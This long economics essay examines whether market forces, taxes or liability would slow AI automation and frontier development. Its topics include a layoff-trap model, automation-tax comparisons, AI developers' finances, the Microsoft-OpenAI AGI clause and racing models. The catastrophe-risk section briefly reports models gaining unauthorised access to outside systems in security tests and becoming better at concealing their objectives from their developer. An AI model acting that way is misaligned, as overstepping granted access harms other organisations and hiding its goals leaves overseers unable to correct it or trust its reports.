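A firm stops automating when *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k* × *a* reaches zero. A policy changes how much the firm automates only if it changes one of those terms, and several popular proposals change none of them.

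A *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job, raises spending, so firms sell more. But a firm's sales rise by the same amount whatever share of its work it automates, so replacing one more worker is exactly as profitable as before. A tax on profits also leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. If the government takes a quarter of a firm's profit, the level of automation that maximises the firm's profit before tax also maximises the three quarters it keeps.

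A tax on each automated task does enter the calculation. It should equal the part of the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals:

tax per task = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

The charge cuts the firm's saving from 0.70 to 0.40. Subtracting the 0.05 it already loses in sales leaves 0.35, so the firm automates 35 percent of its tasks, the best common rate. Economists call such a charge a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they cause others.

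With the seven-firm values, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Rate firms choose | Best common rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Basic income | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Profit tax | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Retraining doubles replaced income to 60% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

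Retraining narrows the gap without reducing automation. It makes each replacement less harmful to demand, so firms can make more of them for the same loss of demand. Sharing profits with workers helps surprisingly little. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 61 percent of their tasks. A firm also wouldn't share its profits voluntarily, because it would get back about 7 cents in sales for every dollar it gave its workers.

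Firms might well oppose the tax, even though it solves their problem. Each would automate 35 percent of its tasks and pay 0.30 on each of those, an average of 0.105 across all its tasks. Its profit would then be 0.044 lower than if no firm automated, whereas without the tax it was 0.016 higher. If the government returned all the revenue to firms in equal payments, profit would be 0.061 higher than with no automation. If it gave the revenue to workers instead, who spend half of it in the industry, profit would be about 0.009 higher, still a little less than without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, particularly on retraining. If retraining works, it raises η and so lowers the tax needed later.

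Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* accepts that the trap exists but blames the economists' conclusion about basic income on "a flawed assumption". The economists say their result does not cover every design. For example, a payment that goes only to displaced workers raises η and narrows the gap.

The model also treats the basic income as extra spending that nobody pays for, which is open to question. If a government funded it through an income tax, workers who lost their jobs would stop paying that tax, so their spending would fall by less than the model assumes. Demand would then hold up better, provided the government replaced the lost revenue by taxing people who would otherwise have saved the money.

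A large enough basic income could restore all the sales that firms had lost, even if automation stayed at 65 percent. It would not correct the firms' decisions, but it could still prevent the collapse in demand that people fear.

Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, supports the automation tax but rejects the finding on basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a dividend for displaced workers. The shorter week and the dividend fit the model well because they support workers' spending. Price cuts fit less well because they help households but don't restore the revenue that firms in the industry have lost.

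Any such tax needs a way to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records, which a tax authority can demand but a rival firm cannot. From these, the authority could see that a bank had cut its support staff and bought AI. It would learn much less about a new bank that never hired support staff, even though that bank might take customers from the old one and destroy just as many jobs. A country that taxed automation alone might also drive it abroad, so the economists suggest international coordination or border charges, like those in carbon policy.

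American tax law currently encourages automation. The effective tax rate is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The figures build on a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this bias has led companies to automate work that machines do hardly better than people. Taxing labour, software and equipment more equally would reduce the saving from automation without requiring a count of tasks. It would not match the charge to the sales that rivals lose, but it looks much easier to administer.

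### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which is too pessimistic. Relaxing that assumption changes the result less than one might expect. Firms automate 61 percent of their tasks if owners spend half of their profits there, and 48 percent if owners spend 90 percent. The best common rate stays at 35 percent in both cases.

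Falling wages also reduce the gap. As firms dismiss workers, more people compete for the remaining jobs, so wages drop and replacing workers with AI saves less money. In one of the economists' examples, where wages would fall by half if firms automated everything, firms choose a rate of 44 percent, while the best common rate is 26 percent. If wages fell almost to the cost of AI, firms would stop replacing people altogether. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly call this a Pyrrhic solution, since workers would keep their jobs but earn little more than the AI costs.

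The assumption about lost income matters most. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and automation would increase demand. Each firm would then receive only a seventh of the extra sales it created, so firms would automate too little. With η at 1.2, they would choose 71 percent automation when 80 percent would be best for them all, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

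Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the construction of data centres as a possible source of such jobs, but they think most economies are well below that point, because research on earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. That evidence is weaker than it looks because it follows the people who lost their jobs, whereas demand depends on everyone's income. A bookkeeper who loses work to a spreadsheet may never recover financially, while the financial analysts who use the spreadsheet earn and spend more than the bookkeepers did. An estimate of η for the economy would have to include the analysts' income too.

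Workers may also resist automation, which the model leaves out. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) studies AI that must learn a job from the person doing it. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

In Gans and Landry's model, a worker can cooperate with AI training or quietly obstruct it. Because the training ends the job anyway, the threat of dismissal is weaker, and the employer has to pay more to get the worker to cooperate. Firms that pay only wages may then train AI more slowly, and adopt it less often, than would be efficient. A credible bonus for completing the training removes the delay. The model doesn't include lost demand, so it doesn't refute the layoff trap, but it does mean that competing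 firms will not always automate too fast.

A deeper difficulty is that the basic model lets the price of goods fall but keeps wages and the cost of AI fixed in money terms. When spending falls, the price drops until customers buy everything, and firms lose because their revenue shrinks while their costs per task don't. Those costs could plausibly stay fixed for a few years, but over a longer period wages, rents and the price of AI would probably adjust as well.

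Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have moved towards this more limited claim. In March they wrote that "only" an automation tax could eliminate the excess. In the abstract that Ganz quotes in August, they write that such a tax can eliminate it, and they place the model in a "transitioning economy". Even in March, they allowed that the effect might be too small to detect if displaced workers found new work as fast as firms automated. The trap is more believable as a hazard of rapid change than as a permanent feature of competition.

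The economists would treat shrinking profits during large layoffs as evidence of the trap. Ordinary competitive models predict that a cost-cutting technology raises profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without lost demand. The economists would look first at industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. American profits as a whole were rising strongly in mid-2026 and showed no sign of the trap, although losses in one of these industries might not show up in a national total. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

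### The missing developer

The economists describe modeling a single industry as a cautious choice, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But a single-industry model also leaves out some spending. Firms pay *c* for every automated task, and the model doesn't count that money as anyone's income. In reality it goes to AI developers, chipmakers, power companies and their employees, who all buy things.

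In the frictionless example the five firms lose 0.60 per task, which is exactly what they pay for AI. If the AI suppliers spent all of that money on the industry's products, the loss would disappear. If they spent half, each firm would lose 0.30 but would still find it profitable to automate. Whether the trap harms business as a whole therefore depends partly on what AI suppliers do with their income.

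The firms in the trap all adopt AI and have no say over how capable it becomes. A tax on automated tasks would slow research only to the extent that it reduced developers' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suspect that including AI development would make the problem worse, since firms racing to automate may invest in AI that replaces workers rather than AI that helps them. The developer would receive that money, and would have a commercial reason to object only if its own sales came to depend on the lost wages.

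## Would AI developers themselves lose money by going further?

A developer's sales depend very little on the wages that its products replace. In the seven-firm illustration, an employer pays 0.30 for AI to do a task, and the displaced worker ends up 0.70 poorer. The developer gains 0.30 in revenue and, if workers spend 1 percent of their income on its products, loses 0.007. Its revenue would fall only if workers spent more than about 43 percent of their income on its products. A deep slump could still hurt the developer because its business customers would have less work to automate, but that loss would come late.

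Developers may have other selfish reasons to stop, such as rising training costs, cheap imitators, profits they already earn, awkward contracts, and lawsuits. Any of these could in principle restrain one firm without its rivals' agreement, but only if it outweighed the money the firm expected to make by continuing.

### What developers earn, owe and expect

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times what it was a year earlier. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, but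 excluding pay in shares and charitable gifts, the company made a profit of $1.6 billion.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and is still far from making a profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, though a later report puts it at $13.5 billion.

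Both companies have also promised to buy large amounts of computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's contracts at $630 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has committed $750 billion through 2030 and expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

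| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating result, same quarter | Adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Computing commitments | $630 billion to $800 billion | $750 billion |

Investors expect much larger sales than these. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A company about to sell shares has an incentive to name a large number, but even 1 percent of that market would bring in $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

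According to an essay on the website Keep the Future Human, labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion. AI companies, according to the essay, expect employers to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a person's labour, but don't expect that person to pay as much for productivity tools. If this is right, the largest revenues lie beyond the threshold in the lost-customers argument.

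### Rising costs and small leads

Researchers have found that a model's errors shrink with its size roughly according to a power law, so each doubling in size brings a smaller improvement. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on an effective altruism forum, lists these diminishing returns among several reasons why a firm might not build a system as general as a person. At some point the next improvement would cost more than customers would pay for it.

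Smaller technical gains can still be worth more money. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI and its electricity supply. A developer chooses a capability level *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the frontier, the best that current methods can reach. Reaching *x* takes computing power equal to *x*^(1 + α), so a higher α makes the computing requirement rise faster with capability. In the model, the developer has strong reason to push to the frontier when the value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to produce it.

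The invented numbers below show why this matters for a threshold. The developer's cost is 8*x*², and its revenue is either 10*x* or 10*x*³.

| Capability | Cost | Profit if revenue is 10*x* | Profit if revenue is 10*x*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.34 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −0.75 |
| 0.625 | 3.13 | 3.13 | −0.68 |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 3.00 | −0.28 |
| 1.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the slower-growing revenue, the developer makes the most profit at 0.625 and loses money on every step past it. It would stop at this commercial threshold without law, conscience or anyone's cooperation. With the faster-growing revenue, the developer loses money at every level below 0.8, so it has no such stopping point and either goes all the way or never starts.

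Replacing employees probably resembles the second case. If an AI can do nine tenths of an accountant's job, the employer still has to pay an accountant, though perhaps one with a lighter workload. The employer saves the whole salary only when the AI can do the last tenth too. The final technical step may therefore be the profitable one, even if it is small and expensive.

So far, Anthropic's revenue has risen relative to its computing costs. Tully reports that it earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are averages over everything the company sells, so they don't show what the next model will return, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic has already passed the point where further progress loses money.

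Competition moves that point further out. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 and have equally good models. Training the next model costs 15. The new model doesn't enlarge the market, but if only one developer has it, that developer gets 70 of the 100.

| | Developer B keeps its model | Developer B trains the next one |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A keeps its model** | 50, 50 | 30, 55 |
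| **Developer A trains the next one** | 55, 30 | 35, 35 |

Both developers train a new model, and each ends up with 35 instead of 50. The new models add nothing to the developers' combined sales, so the two together waste the money they spend on training. Yet each would pay up to 20 for a new model, because that is how much revenue it gains or protects. The forum post mentions "superstar economics", in which the best search engine might be 100 times as profitable as the second best. If the leader here took 99 of the 100 in revenue, each developer would pay up to 49.

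The market for AI is not that lopsided, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only about 1.7 times OpenAI's. But the relative quality of models does seem to drive sales. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November 2026, 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, and that insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model. Anthropic's growth had slowed a few months earlier, with revenue rising 45 percent in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal demand may also have contributed.

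Long contracts further weaken the cost argument. About 70 percent of the $630 billion that Tully counts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would owe about $441 billion even if it never trained another model. While demand is strong, training takes up machines that could be serving customers, and Anthropic loses those sales. If demand disappoints, the machines stand idle and training on them costs very little extra, so a fall in sales can make research cheaper.

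A developer that cannot pay for computing power still has to slow its research, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target to $20 billion and has struggled to reach even that. But investors seem to be holding back because OpenAI is growing too slowly and losing ground to Anthropic, and the obvious way to win them back is to build a better model.

### Cheap imitators

A lead also has to last long enough to repay its cost. Benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from the data company PitchBook. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap with the leading models. The software developer Simon Willison described one of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price" in the title of a blog post.

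If the extra profit from a lead fades at the same rate, the total is easy to calculate:

total extra profit = extra profit per month at the start × half-life in months ÷ 0.693

Faster imitation can make an advance unprofitable for the firm that pays for it. If a lead initially earns a firm an extra $1 billion a month, it brings in about $8.7 billion in total when those extra earnings halve every six months, and about $17.3 billion when they halve every 12. A firm that spent $12 billion training the model would lose money in the first case and make a profit in the second.

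If copying were cheap enough, every developer would prefer to let another go first, which could in theory slow research without any agreement among them. Microsoft's AI chief told staff in October that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). If followers can regularly save that much, developing a model first is a poor investment.

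But imitation also reduces the profits of a firm that stands still. If the half-life were six months, a developer that stopped with the $1 billion lead would earn only $250 million a month from it a year later. The developer's choice depends on the difference between its profits from advancing and from stopping, and imitation lowers both. Gui and Dai find something similar when they add competition to their model. In a moderate-sized market, thinner margins make developers more careful about energy costs, but when demand is strong enough, both developers continue to the frontier.

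Customers don't always leave as soon as a rival catches up, either. PitchBook's analysts distinguish benchmark leads from switching costs, which last much longer. They estimate that Anthropic has 54 percent of the market for coding tools sold to businesses. Engineers at its customers have built Claude Code into their testing and compliance systems. Customers who can't easily leave give Anthropic time to earn back what it spent on a training run. They might also let it pause development for a while, though they may still choose a different supplier for their next project.

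A developer worried about imitators can also keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Fear of copying might then delay releases while speeding up research.

### Protecting existing profits

A company with a profitable product has less to gain from a better one than a newcomer does, because the new product would take customers from the company's existing one. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the *replacement effect*. It is the most respectable theoretical support for the claim that AI developers would hold back to avoid losing revenue.

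Suppose a company that has the market to itself earns 10 from its current model. A better model would earn 14 instead and cost 6 to develop. The company would not develop it, because its sales profit would rise by only 4, less than the development cost. A newcomer with no existing product would develop it if it could take over the market, because it would gain the full 14.

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that the company cannot count on keeping its profit of 10, because a newcomer might develop the better model first. Suppose the newcomer would then earn 8 and leave the old company with 3. The old company would earn 14 if it developed the model first, so it would pay up to 11 to do so, while the newcomer would pay at most 8. The old company would pay more because competition lowers total profit from 14 to 11. It therefore develops a model it would not have wanted if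 no newcomer could enter the market.

Their reasoning assumes that whoever innovates first can shut the other out, through a patent or something like it. An AI developer gets a lead of some months instead, which makes being first less valuable. Jennifer Reinganum added in 1983 that if nobody knows when a research project will succeed, an established firm may invest less than its challenger, because success would end profits it is still collecting. Neither point gives much reason to expect restraint. In Reinganum's version, the established firm slows down, but the challenger still brings the new technology to market.

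The leading AI developers also have few profits to protect. OpenAI loses money, and Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Google and Microsoft have far more to lose, since AI could replace web searches or the office workers for whom companies buy software licences. But each would rather lose those sales to its own AI than to OpenAI. Microsoft has also protected itself against that loss through its arrangements with OpenAI, from which it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

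The replacement effect would restrain research if one company led by many years and nobody could catch up. That company might well choose to keep selling its existing model rather than develop a better one. No developer is in that position, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each lost ground to the other within a single year.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, one of the most important contracts in the AI industry made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depend on how capable that technology was. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous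 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Once OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which may have given it leverage over Microsoft, its largest backer. In an article on the companies' restructured deal, Fortune (2025) noted that Microsoft had reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

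In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder pointed out, so this threshold was a long way off. By the time OpenAI reached it, Microsoft would also have received much of what it hoped to earn. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case.

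Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms in October 2025. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The revenue-sharing agreement would also last until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period.

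In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure had not changed, but two months later new terms made both largely irrelevant. Under the terms Microsoft announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

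The clause had always been an odd brake on AI development, because AGI would be costly for Microsoft, while OpenAI did the research and stood to gain. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. At the $50 billion annual rate of late 2026, that would be about $10 billion a year. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have ended the arrangement by building AGI and persuading the panel that it had done so. Microsoft's interest, by contrast, was mostly in delaying the declaration, because it could gain from ever more capable models as long as nobody called them AGI.

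One part of the old arrangement does seem to have restrained a developer. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it couldn't before. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone declared that it had been reached, it still had to keep its models below limits on computing power, though these were well above what the leading models then required. A year later Microsoft's AI chief told staff that they had beaten OpenAI.

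Contracts like this could slow research, and two companies can sign or cancel one without asking anyone else. Microsoft and OpenAI removed or weakened each restriction when it got in the way of their business, and the people whom a slower pace might have protected had no say.

### Lawsuits and faults that customers notice

Developers can also lose money when their products hurt people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods. Other families have since brought similar suits, some alleging that the chatbot reinforced a user's delusions.

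These suits give OpenAI a reason to act alone, since it would have to pay the damages whatever Google or Anthropic did. But they concern a product already in use. The cheapest response is to check users' ages, train the chatbot to handle distress better, or keep some features from children, and OpenAI can do all of that while training a stronger model. A settlement of $1 billion would be about one week's revenue at its current rate. That would hurt OpenAI, which is short of cash, but it would lose much more by falling behind.

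Business customers can punish other visible faults more quickly than a court can. A company that has an AI process 10,000 invoices will notice whether it gets 10 or 100 wrong, and can switch to another supplier. Anthropic's slowdown after customers turned against several of its models suggests that customers do switch. A developer therefore has a strong private reason to withhold an unreliable model until it works. According to the forum post, testing is also harder for a general system than for a narrow one, because nobody can write a test for every task it might do. That could delay a release considerably, but the developer would use the time for more research.

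### Disasters that customers cannot see coming

Customers have no comparable way to judge the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and another has a 1 percent chance. The first has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second, though ten times as dangerous, still has a 90 percent chance. If a buyer starts with no idea which developer is safer and then sees one of them go ten years without a catastrophe, the buyer should raise the probability that it is the safer one from 50 to about 52 percent.

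Near misses are more informative, if developers disclose them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors then bought a record $81 billion of its shares. They may have thought the warnings exaggerated. Or they may have been worried but bought anyway, because they could avoid a fall in the price by selling the shares, while refusing to buy would not protect them from a catastrophe.

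Developers may be becoming less able to assess the risk themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". A developer cannot build a reputation for models that follow its intentions if it struggles to measure how well they do.

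Courts could in principle use liability law to make a developer pay for harm to strangers, which customers cannot do. But a company cannot pay more than it has. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage amounts to an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion can lose only that much, so its shareholders' expected loss is $17.5 billion, and they have no financial reason to care about the other $82.5 billion. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*.

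Insurance often helps with this problem because an insurer that has to cover the damage will charge a reckless firm more than a careful one, so the firm pays for its risk before anything goes wrong. But according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the worst disasters, then, the premium that might have restrained a developer doesn't exist. Whether the prospect of losing the company would be enough to restrain it is a separate question about catastrophe risk.

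### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has long hoped for a *race to the top*, in which one developer shows that safer practices are good for business and its rivals have to copy them. Amodei doesn't think market forces alone will bring this about. In September he warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf quotes this warning with approval but argues that Amodei still trusts the industry too much.

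It is reasonable to hope that profit will lead developers to provide the kind of safety that customers can check. A bank wants an AI that doesn't leak account numbers or obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email. If one developer offers this, the others must match it or lose the bank's business. Developers don't need an agreement with each other for this to happen, and the pressure grows as customers give AI more important work.

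This argument is much less convincing for safety that mainly protects other people. Even a bank that could measure the risk of a catastrophe exactly would bear only a tiny part of the damage, and its choice of supplier would hardly change the total risk, so it has little reason to pay more for a developer that trains its models slowly. Some customers may pay more on principle, as they do for fair-trade coffee, but a bank that did so would have to compete with banks that didn't pay extra.

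Outside inspectors could reveal some hidden risks. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Karpf doubts that this will work. He argues that bank supervisors have desks inside banks because the government requires it, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will either be outmatched or end up working for it. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron. His criticism seems too harsh to justify rejecting the evaluators, who may catch things that nobody else would. But it is a strong reason to doubt that customers will reward slower research, because a report helps only if its readers believe it and have something to lose.

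A developer can also lose customers through restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Ordinary usage rules also cost developers revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its policies. That would be between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half.

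Employees put more direct pressure on research than customers do, because they carry it out. Many joined Anthropic for its safety mission, and the company told investors that some might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. This gives the company a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on its rivals. But employees who leave can join another developer or start one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI now has a larger competitor than it would have had if they had stayed.

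Where safety does attract customers, it gives a developer more money to develop more advanced AI. A bank that finds Claude dependable will use it for more work, and Anthropic can spend the revenue on training the next model.

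## Would the risk of catastrophe stop a firm that has everything to lose?

A developer can survive most of the harm its products do. It can settle a lawsuit or win back a customer, and when its products replace workers, it can collect part of the wages that employers save. But a disaster that ended the economy would also put the developer out of business. So even people who want only profit should slow down when going faster could destroy their whole business.

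The risk of catastrophe is a good reason to expect restraint from a developer with no rivals. Suppose a company is worth 100, and releasing a powerful new model would add 10 but carry a 20 percent chance of ending everything. If the company releases the model now, its expected value is 88. If another year of testing would cut the risk to 2 percent and halve the gain, its expected value after waiting is about 103. The company would therefore wait even if it cared only about profit.

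If the model were ten times safer, the risk would be 2 percent today and 0.2 percent after a year of testing. Releasing now would have an expected value of about 108, compared with about 105 for waiting, so the company would release now. In this example, profit gives the company a reason to avoid a 20 percent chance of ending everything, but not a 2 percent chance.

### How much of the loss falls on the firm

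Under *limited liability*, a developer's shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the larger the catastrophe, the smaller their part of the loss. If a catastrophe destroyed ten years of the world's output, or about $1,000 trillion, Anthropic's shareholders would lose at most their $1.75 trillion stake, which is less than 0.2 percent of that loss, not counting the value of any lives lost.

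In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average. The same risk would cost Anthropic's shareholders an expected $1.75 million. Häggström hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but the ratio of deaths to dollars lost is the same at larger risks. At 1 percent, the expected toll is 80 million people, and the shareholders' expected loss is only about three months of the company's revenue.

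Developers also release one model after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 percent for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that if developers applied such a figure to each release, the risks would accumulate. At 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

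The people who run a company would lose their lives and families in a catastrophe, as well as their shares, so they have far more reason to be careful than profit alone would give them. Fear of death may restrain them more than the profit motive does, but it works only on people who believe in the danger.

### Why investors may ignore the end of money

The economist James Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that investors have little reason to consider the risk of catastrophe. He assumed that a company trying to build artificial general intelligence would fail, make its investors rich, or change the world so much that money lost its value. The last outcome could be extinction or a paradise in which nobody needs money. Either way, an investor who bought the company's shares would end up no better or worse off than one who bought something else.

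Miller compares this to a bet on whether an asteroid will destroy the Earth. Anyone should be willing to stake everything on a miss, because nobody will be around to collect if it hits. In the MIRI interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he describes a company that attracts investors by making its research more dangerous. The eightfold return in this version is invented.

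| | Safer plan | More dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investors get back eight times their money | 10% | 10% |
| The company fails and life goes on | 90% | 0% |
| Money loses its value | 0% | 90% |
| Average return per dollar if money keeps its value | $0.80 | $8.00 |

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Miller for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this danger differs from the asteroid because investors can refuse to fund it. Miller replied that a self-interested investor considers only how much their own money changes the risk. For most investors that change is close to zero, since somebody else will probably fund the company, and if nobody does, another company will probably build the same thing.

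In a reply printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". He expected a whole industry of firms each making small improvements, rather than one firm suddenly transforming the world. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a sudden leap is sufficiently unlikely.

Hanson also pointed out that most private firms have a controlling shareholder in charge, who would probably think about scenarios in which money loses its value. This seems the best objection, because a founder who decides when to train the next model can perhaps change the risk, unlike someone who buys a hundred shares. Miller's argument therefore explains why the stock market is unlikely to restrain a developer, as when investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings, but it is much weaker when applied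 to the people who run the firm.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Even a founder controls only one company. Suppose three developers are each worth 100, and one of them can gain 5 by speeding up, but doing so adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. That developer speeds up because it gains 5 and loses only an expected 3. The other two also lose an expected 3 each, and this combined loss of 6 is called the hazard externality. Together, the three are 4 poorer on average.

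In Gan's model, each of *N* equal developers counts only one *N*th of the damage that its speed does to the industry. Waiting a month costs a developer 0.25 percent of its value, because later money is worth less. A single owner of all the developers would delay them all by another month if that lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent. One of three separate developers removes only a third as much hazard by waiting alone, so it waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least 0.75 percent. A prize for arriving first raises that threshold much further. Gan leaves the public's losses out of both calculations, so even the single owner is less careful than the public would want.

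In this example, each developer adds to the danger, so one that slows down reduces it. Restraint achieves less if the danger comes from whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI. In that case, a developer that stops gives up the prize, and if its rival is just as careless, everyone faces the same risk as before.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

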